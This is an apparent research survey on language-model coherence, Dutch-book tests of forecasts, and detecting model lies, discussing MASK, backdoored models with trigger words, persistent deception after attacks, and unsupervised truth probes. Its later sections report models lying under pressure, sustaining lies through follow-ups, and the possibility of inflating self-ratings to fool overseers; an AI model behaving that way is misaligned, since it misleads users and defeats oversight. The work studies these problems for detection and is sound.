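*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that such laws apply to language models. One is that a degree of belief, or credence, applies to a proposition, such as "Paris is in France", whereas a token probability applies to a word. Another is that a model trained only to predict text has no obvious reason to be coherent, because its training text contradicts itself.

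A more basic objection is that beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed if they predict text, whether or not they are true. According to Hofweber and colleagues, such a model therefore doesn't generally have beliefs, even if it represents the world.

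They argue that further training can change this, because rewarding a model for truthful answers makes truth part of what its internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. They define the model's credence in a proposition p by asking it "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability that it agrees by the total probability that it agrees or disagrees. Agreement includes "yes", "sure" and any other way of agreeing, but counting only "yes" and "no" gives an approximation. The definition doesn't require a model's credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so it doesn't assume that the model is coherent.

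Their case for requiring coherence comes from a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p. One of them is true and the other false, so the sum of its squared errors is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52.

With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.50 whichever was true. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. A model that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. If its credences are incoherent, the cause may be contradictory training text rather than faulty reasoning. Hofweber and colleagues note that the two are hard to separate in current models.

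Smolin and Wilder start from a different view, interpretationism, which they take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Its credence need not be any particular token probability. Framing effects and noise count against a belief only insofar as they make the system harder to predict.

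A simple risk calculator could pass the same test, which is a problem for this reply. If the calculator computed one number from a patient's age and blood pressure and applied a fixed cut-off to each question, its answers would be perfectly predictable from that number. An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a very limited belief, or require success over a much wider range of behaviour before attributing belief. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open and concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim. It fitted simple models to choices between two options, each described by four graded attributes, and found support only for a weak form of belief confined to the decision at hand.

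The two views interpret contradictions between readouts differently. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B about a statement and its negation, its first-token probabilities often favoured "no" to both. Under Hofweber and colleagues' definition, those probabilities are approximately the model's credences, so its beliefs are incoherent. An interpretationist would treat them as one set of answers among many and allow that the model may still have a coherent belief that its other answers reveal more accurately.

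## Betting against a model's forecasts to find errors without labels

Whether or not a model has beliefs, people can treat its probabilities as prices for bets. If the probabilities contradict each other, a bettor can profit without knowing which events will happen, and the size of the profit shows how serious the contradiction is.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that gives the event a 40% chance should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for $0.40, its average payout at that probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* calls this the fair-price assumption.

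### A ranking that contradicts the prices

Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.40 and event B a probability of 0.35, but ranks B as likelier. A bettor can exploit this in three steps:

1. Buy a B ticket from the model for $0.35.
2. Swap the B ticket for the model's A ticket plus a fee of one cent. According to the model's ranking, the B ticket is worth more, so it should accept a small enough fee.
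3. Sell the A ticket back to the model for $0.40.

The bettor ends up with no tickets and a gain of $0.06, whatever happens to A and B. This sure gain depends on the ranking, because the two prices alone are coherent. One probability distribution can give A 40% and B 35%.

The bettor gains the difference between the two prices plus the fee. If the prices tie, the bettor earns only the fee. A contradiction between prices of 0.40 and 0.39 earns two cents, but a discordance rate would count it as much as one between 0.90 and 0.10.

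A bettor can exploit a disagreement between a model's ranking and its prices even if the two come from separate conversations in which the model reasoned differently. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) makes this point about prices that change with the format of a question, arguing that the deployed system loses money whatever the reasons behind its prices.

### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

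A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit. In the simplest case, exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A bettor sells the agent a ticket on each event that pays $1 if the event happens. The agent pays $1.10 for the two tickets and gets back exactly $1.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent. So if no Dutch book exists, no other test of the same probabilities can show that they are incoherent. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes the theorem especially useful for evaluating models, because one search for a Dutch book covers all the laws of probability at once.

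Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee:

profit = max over b of ( min over j of Σ b(i) · [M(i, j) − p(i)] ), with Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1.

Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i, and b(i) is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. M(i, j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the bets with the largest worst-case profit, and the limit on the total stake keeps that profit finite. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

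One of their examples concerns a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges for a total of $0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. The bettor keeps the $0.0111 difference whatever the return is, because the payouts cancel if it falls between −1 and 1, and no ticket pays if it falls elsewhere.

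The profit also equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the example, changing each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. Since the true probabilities are also coherent, a Dutch book proves, without an answer key, that at least one of the model's probabilities is wrong by at least the profit.

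### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as a return below −1 or a return outside the middle two ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, and collected 365,100 answers, including all the variations.

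GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. Betting against it earned an average profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked, and at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005, and 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, so little of the incoherence came from noise. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent. Betting against it earned an average of 0.1994 per dollar, almost a hundred times as much, which means that on average at least one of its 14 probabilities was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more.

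The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts of 50% every time score 0.25. The models' scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.914. This could partly be because next-day returns are hard to predict. Someone who correctly assumed that the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve would expect a score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. With so little to know, a model does badly mainly by straying from sensible base rates, which incoherent probabilities must do. The correlation could be weaker for questions where knowledge matters more.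 Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

Even with only 100 stock-days, incoherence showed statistically clear differences for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score, which measures accuracy. Incoherence can also be measured before anyone knows the outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

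#### The effect of irrelevant details

In another test, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some increased its incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note saying the user's gut feeling was that the probability was around 70%. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee had a significant effect.

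A note could reasonably change a model's forecasts if it contained information, but the new probabilities should still be consistent with each other. A number in the note, such as 70%, can make them inconsistent by shifting every answer towards it. Suppose a model gives an event 30% and its opposite 70%, and the note moves each answer a quarter of the way to 70%. The first rises to 40% and the second stays at 70%, so they add up to 110%.

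Dragonevskiy offers a more general reason why context matters. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each writes 70% of their text in their own style and 30% in the other's. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 70% probability in the asserter's style and 30% in the denier's. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim at $0.30 in the denier's style, sell it at $0.70 in the asserter's and keep $0.40. More training on the same kind of text wouldn't fix this, because style in that text is evidence about who is writing. It stops being evidence when a user chooses the style. The proof describes an idealized case, so it doesn't establish why GPT-OSS-120B reacted to the notes.

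Adding relevant information didn't always help either. The model became more coherent when given a count of how often past returns fell in each range, but less coherent when told to do the counting itself or when given a news headline about the company. It was also less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or several days, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar effect with questions about future events. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced Dutch books in more than half of the cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced them in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. As with rankings and probabilities given in one reply, this coherence is weaker evidence of a stable belief than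 coherence across separate conversations.

### The earlier benchmark and a check that nobody seems to have run

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already used guaranteed profits to score forecasts of real events. They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten rules of probability, including the rules for negation and entailment. Unlike Andrews and Sarkar, they assumed that the price moves as the bettor trades. For an event priced at p and its opposite priced at q, the guaranteed profit is then

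−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

Prices of 0.50 and 0.60 give a profit of 0.010, which was the threshold for failing a check. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.10 away from 1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

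The table shows the correlation between the average profit and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
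| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models do better in general. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined profit measure predicted Brier scores only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster that counts simulated outcomes. It correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

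Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the consistent probabilities that a bettor would use against them. This reduced violations of the rules they had corrected for, but it didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Training for accuracy may improve consistency more than enforcing consistency improves accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small Qwen3-8B to forecast and then ran the same ten checks. The profit a bettor could guarantee fell by 15% overall, although the model got worse on negation.

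In an appendix, Paleka and colleagues suggested a check that would directly test whether a model's rankings agree with its stated probabilities. A researcher would ask the model for the probabilities of two events and, separately, which event is more likely. The model should pick the event it gave the higher probability. No later study appears to have run this check on forecasts.

Neither of the two closest studies measured how often a model's rankings contradict the probabilities it states. Ford and colleagues compared separate values with direct comparisons, but for flights, apartments and hotel rooms rather than probabilities. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of cases by how probable a statement was given a passage, then built probability estimates from the comparisons. These estimates were no more accurate than those obtained by asking for probabilities directly,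 and the comparisons were least reliable when the two cases had similar probabilities.

The missing experiment would need little more than the existing benchmark and one extra question per pair. Researchers could calculate how much a bettor would gain from each contradiction and report the average gain alongside the discordance rate. They would still need to repeat the questions to allow for noise.

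### From unreliable models to unreliable answers

A correlation between models can't show someone using a forecast whether that particular answer is wrong. *Latent Coherence* examined individual questions using the law of total probability. In one question, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless.

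The correct answers fit together. The source has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and the chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it isn't, so the overall chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The violation is the difference between the log-odds of the model's direct answer and the log-odds of the answer rebuilt from its other estimates. For example, a direct answer of 45% and a rebuilt answer of 30.7% would give a violation of 0.61. Within each of the seven models tested, direct answers with larger violations tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

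Part of this relationship is unavoidable. The violation, meaning the gap between two answers to one question, can't be larger than their two errors added together, so a large violation means at least one answer is far from the truth. Both answers can be wrong in the same way, though, so a small violation doesn't show that either is accurate.

Some violations come from the wording of the question and would shrink if a researcher averaged the answers to several wordings. To separate these from persistent violations, *Latent Coherence* asked some questions in three ways and calculated

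persistent violation = √( average of r̄² − σ²/3 ),

where r̄ is an item's average violation over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average violation, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. GLM's figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. Averaging would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. The correlations with error used only one wording, so they don't show whether persistent violations are a better warning than temporary ones.

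The violation also doesn't show which answer to trust. When a model's two answers were far apart, the rebuilt one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. To learn which kind of answer to prefer for each model, a researcher would have to check some of its answers against known correct answers.

### Repairing forecasts with their evidence

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example of how making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40 and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. The second can't be higher than the first, and the smallest correction sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast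 was already right and the correction makes that forecast worse.

A theorem that Dragonevskiy extends from earlier work guarantees that such a correction improves the total Brier score for all the related forecasts, whatever happens, but it doesn't guarantee that each forecast improves. In the second case, the forecasts' total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.040 to 0.025, even though the first forecast gets worse.

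Yuan and colleagues address this by using the evidence behind each forecast. GPT-5.1 searches the web and gives a probability with its reasons for the original question and for related questions that another model wrote. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the probabilities and reasons together and revises each forecast. Its training rewards accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts about equally. The table shows the change on 1,587 questions published after the training data.

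| Method | Brier score | Totals that should equal 1 | Order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision using the evidence | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest consistent correction | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two columns show the change in the size of the violations. Two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. Without the written reasons, the trained method's improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The contradiction shows that the forecasts need attention, but most of the gain in accuracy comes from the evidence. The method needs past outcomes for training, but it doesn't need answers to the questions it revises.

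*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about statistical models that update as data arrive. For such a model to be coherent, its current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. Otherwise a bettor can guarantee a profit by trading before and after the update. In the paper's experiments, greater incoherence made a model's choices more vulnerable to distortion, but the harm from those distortions depended mainly on the model's accuracy. The paper therefore treats incoherence as a sign of a possible problem, not proof of one.

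### Forecasters that pass every check

A forecaster can be coherent but badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and describe a single possible outcome, so no bettor can guarantee a profit. A bettor who knows something about stocks would still win almost every time, but only because of that knowledge.

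Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% also passes simple checks such as negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability. This forecaster passes seven of their ten checks. The three it fails include the first two in the table above, which had the highest correlations with accuracy on the forecasting-site questions. For example, it fails the rule P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B), which would require 0.25 to equal 0.50. A check that this forecaster fails is likely to be a better sign of accuracy than one it passes.

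Dragonevskiy's experiments show that real models can move towards these extremes. Training small models to avoid Dutch books cut the profits from negation about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term prevented this without reducing accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost fully confident on most questions, so some of its coherence came from the same kind of certainty as the stock forecaster's.

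## Whether a contradiction can reveal a lie

A lying model and a mistaken one can give the same wrong answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by comparing what a model asserts with what it believes. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it asserts something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. For example, a model that wrongly believes a bridge opened in 1932 is honest if it says 1932. If it says 1934 to mislead someone, it is lying, even if the bridge did open in 1934.

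Suppose a model tells a customer that a ladder is safe, but in another conversation puts the chance that it is safe at 20%. The model may have lied to the customer, but it may instead have stated the probability badly or changed its belief between conversations.

A contradiction is good evidence of a lie only under three conditions. The model must have a belief that lasts from one question to the next. The motive to mislead must distort one answer less than the other. A model trying to sell a ladder in both conversations, for example, would not meet this condition. Finally, the model must not adjust its later answers to protect the lie.

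A contradiction is weak evidence of a lie if honest answers often contradict each other too. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are lies, and a check finds contradictions in 60% of the lies and 20% of the honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 30 lies and 190 honest answers, so only about 14% of the flagged answers would be lies.

### Establishing a belief first

MASK has 1,500 examples, each with a proposition whose truth is known. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false, for example in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the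 positions.

If the neutral answers conflict, MASK records that the model has no belief, so its answer under pressure can't count as a lie. This keeps most random variation out of the lie count. A model that guessed at random would still give three matching yes-or-no answers 25% of the time, and matching answers to all five questions about 6% of the time. Ren and colleagues also avoided pressure prompts that claimed to present new evidence, because those might change the model's belief instead of its willingness to state it.

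Among the ten models listed, all leading models in early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy but lower on honesty. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. The lie rate is a share of all examples, including those where the model has no consistent belief, and larger models pass the belief check more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the propositions and a large one on 90%, and each lies in half of those cases. Their lie rates would be 25% and 45%, although they differ only in how often they have consistent beliefs.

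MASK relies on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly deceive someone, and doesn't measure intent directly. As a check, the researchers showed GPT-4o its own answers and asked about them in a way meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its assigned role. Its admissions and denials of lying matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases MASK had classed as clearly honest or clearly lying. This supports the classification, but a model can recognize that a statement is false without having intended to mislead anyone.

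### Asking about truth and commitment separately

MASK takes the model's belief from a separate conversation. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would report its doubts in the same reply as the deceptive answer. The experiments used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 334 MASK items, 300 DeceptionBench scenarios involving conflicting motives or outside pressure, and 100 ethical choices from the ThoughtCrime set.

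Each model answered under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral and another called for a persuasive answer. The other three called for a factually incorrect answer, either stated plainly, made to look honest, or made to look honest with maximum certainty. GPT-5-Nano judged whether each response was deceptive, based on the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect).

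After answering, the models rated themselves on two ten-step scales, which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. Belief, b, is how likely the answer is to be factually correct. Commitment, c, is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged. The researchers also collected two measures based on token probabilities. P(True) is the probability of "True" when the model sees the question and its answer in a new conversation and judges whether the answer is correct. C is the average probability of the tokens in the original response.

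They made six signals from these four numbers. Each signal should be higher for deceptive responses. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for the two sets of instructions that didn't ask for anything false.

| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief: 1 − b | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low commitment: 1 − c | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
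| Commitment above belief: c − b | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low P(True): 1 − P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Commitment above P(True): c − P(True) | 0.616 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Low token probability: 1 − C | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Low belief was the best signal of deception in all four columns. The two signals that measure a contradiction, c − b and c − P(True), did worse in every case than low belief and low P(True) on their own, probably because commitment also fell in deceptive responses, though by less than belief. If belief falls by 0.4 and commitment by 0.1, the gap grows by only 0.3, and it also includes the noise in commitment.

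GPT-OSS-20B gave only about 30 deceptive responses on DeceptionBench, too few for a precise comparison. Low token probability had an AUROC of 0.754 and low belief had 0.600. The highest figure in the study, 0.99, comes from combining all five sets of instructions, which is an easier test because a signal can score well just by reflecting whether the model was told to give a false answer.

#### What the low belief means

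Some evidence suggests that the motive to mislead affected the belief rating less than it affected the answer. When Asad and colleagues told the models to add maximum certainty to their false answers, Qwen's average commitment on ThoughtCrime rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while its average belief stayed low, going from 0.073 to 0.054. The low ratings also didn't depend entirely on the original conversation. When Qwen and GLM used a new conversation to re-rate the answers they had given under neutral instructions, average belief was 0.16–0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.77–0.81 for the others.

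But the models had no reason to hide their doubts from the person asking for the ratings. A model trying to deceive its overseers would have a motive to give a high belief rating as well, and the study didn't test models trained to manipulate the ratings.

The scenarios also make some of the ratings hard to interpret. One cast the model as a salesperson and asked how to make customers believe that counterfeit fashion was authentic. Qwen advised describing the items' luxurious look without naming a brand, and rated this advice as strongly defensible but "almost certainly incorrect". Since advice isn't a factual claim, the low rating may mean that Qwen judged the advice unethical. The study calls this kind of deception emergent because the researchers' instructions didn't request it, even though the scenario asked for it.

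The AUROCs compare deceptive responses with all others, including honest mistakes, so they don't show how well low belief separates a lie from a mistake. If a question has two possible answers, an honest model should give its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, so a rating of 10% is suspicious, but on an open question, 10% could be an honest rating of the best available guess.

#### False answers that the model rates as true

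Belief ratings can't expose a false answer that the model rates as true. Asad and colleagues tested this with models that other researchers had trained to give false answers whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name or a morning timestamp. They kept the six combinations of model and trigger that worked reliably and gave usable ratings. In five of them, low belief separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.62–0.85. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-72B triggered by a female name, the AUROC was 0.53, and the average belief rating was 0.866 for false answers and 0.889 for correct ones.

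The ratings can't show whether the trigger changed the model's belief or only its reports. A different consistency check, asking the same question with and without the trigger, would usually produce a contradiction, because the model answered 97% of questions correctly without it and only 6% with it. But the researcher would first have to think of removing the trigger.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to distinguish lies from mistakes using the model's activations. One GPT-2 model learned to give correct answers normally and wrong answers when a trigger appeared. A control model learned only the wrong answers, so it had no correct answer to suppress. Nyoma measured how much of the structure in the activations lay outside the eight strongest directions. This value was 0.165 for the smaller triggered model and 0.077 for its control, although both gave the same wrong answers.

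The difference may come from prompt length rather than from suppressing the truth, because the trigger also lengthened the prompt and this measure can rise with length. Nyoma ruled out length in a later test, but only for Qwen2.5-1.5B lying in a role-play. In that model, the measure was also higher when it made honest mistakes (0.208) than when it answered correctly (0.176), so the measure partly reflects uncertainty. The measure separated lies from mistakes much better in Phi-3-mini. All of these models are small, and the method needs access to activations, which the developers of most commercial models don't provide.

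### Lies that last through follow-up questions

Follow-up questions expose a lie only if the model fails to maintain it. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) reports that after giving a deceptive answer, o1 was still deceptive in 91.12% of follow-ups, and 75.36% of those deceptive replies were consistent with the first lie. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B were deceptive again in only about 7–8% of follow-ups. A single follow-up would therefore expose most of Gemini's and Llama's lies but miss most of o1's.

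Asking more questions should make a lie easier to detect. If a model had a 75% chance of staying consistent with its lie on each question, independently, it would stay consistent through five questions only 24% of the time. Within one conversation the chances aren't independent, because the model can reread its earlier lie and repeat it. In separate conversations it would have to invent the same lie each time, which is another reason to ask related questions separately, provided the model's honest answers are stable enough to compare.

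MASK also tests whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already told. This test, "Doubling Down", is one of the six types of MASK pressure prompt listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The motive to mislead affects both the original answer and the follow-up, so agreement between them is weak evidence of what the model believes.

### Consistency as a source of labels

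Instead of using contradictions to catch false answers, researchers can look for the set of answers that contradict each other least and treat those as the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied this idea to activations. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". A linear probe then converted the activations for the two texts into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each was true. They trained it without labels to minimize

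loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second penalizes the uninformative solution of 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each ending, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes".

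Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most relevant result for lie detection came from a test in which the prompt began with several wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But UnifiedQA was probably imitating the wrong answers rather than trying to deceive anyone, and most of the other models were not misled at all.

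The loss also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever side gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so they needed a little information from the answer key.

#### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can also minimize this loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question instead of truth. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe detects only whether the question mentions an animal.

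The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, the researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to learn whether each review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from the views of a character it is simulating.

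A lie may produce no contradiction, which is a serious problem for detecting lies. A model telling a false story may represent both the truth and the story, and within each, the probabilities of a statement and its negation can sum to 1. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that a dataset may contain features that stand out to the model more than truth does, and that people may be unable to detect them.

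#### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) adds a second requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of claims as true or false and look for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label i given all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. Simple rules determine what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

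One example shows why logic isn't enough to pick out the right labels. It uses four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false, but only four give opposite claims different labels. One of those four labels lying and cheating as the more harmless options. The model's own predictions favour the labels on which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because those labels fit what the model learned about harmlessness in training.

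The search starts with a few random labels. It then labels one claim at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. The table compares the results with those of Burns and colleagues' probe and of a model trained on existing labels, which were correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' judgments for the third.

| Task | Probe | ICM | Trained on existing labels |
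|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Training on ICM's labels almost matched training on correct answers and did better than training on the crowdworkers' judgments. In another test, ICM's labels produced better results than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the ICM labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task. They also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched a version trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

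Most of the benefit came from predictability, and logical consistency contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing the consistency rules made results only moderately worse on common misconceptions, but when the task was to choose between replies, the search almost always ended up giving every claim the same label.

ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. A model might similarly label claims by what most people accept instead of by what is true, if that made the labels easier to predict. The main experiments also used models that had not yet been trained as assistants. These experiments show that consistency can bring out knowledge in a model with no evident motive to hide it, which is easier than getting the truth from a model that is lying.

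#### Why coherence can help

The improvement in accuracy must come from somewhere, since ICM adds no new facts. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from what the model learned before the method was applied. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

coherence = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ given a₁) + log P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

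A highly coherent set of answers can include one that looks less likely on its own. Suppose a model assigns two possible answers to a first question, X and Y, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The best answer to a second question has a probability of 0.5 if X is right and 0.9 if Y is right. The joint probabilities are then 0.30 with X and 0.36 with Y, so considering both questions together changes the answer to the first from X to Y.

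This standard is stricter than consistency. The forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150% was consistent, but a language model would presumably give that set of forecasts a very low probability. A widespread misconception could still score well, because it appears often in the training text and fits with other things people say.

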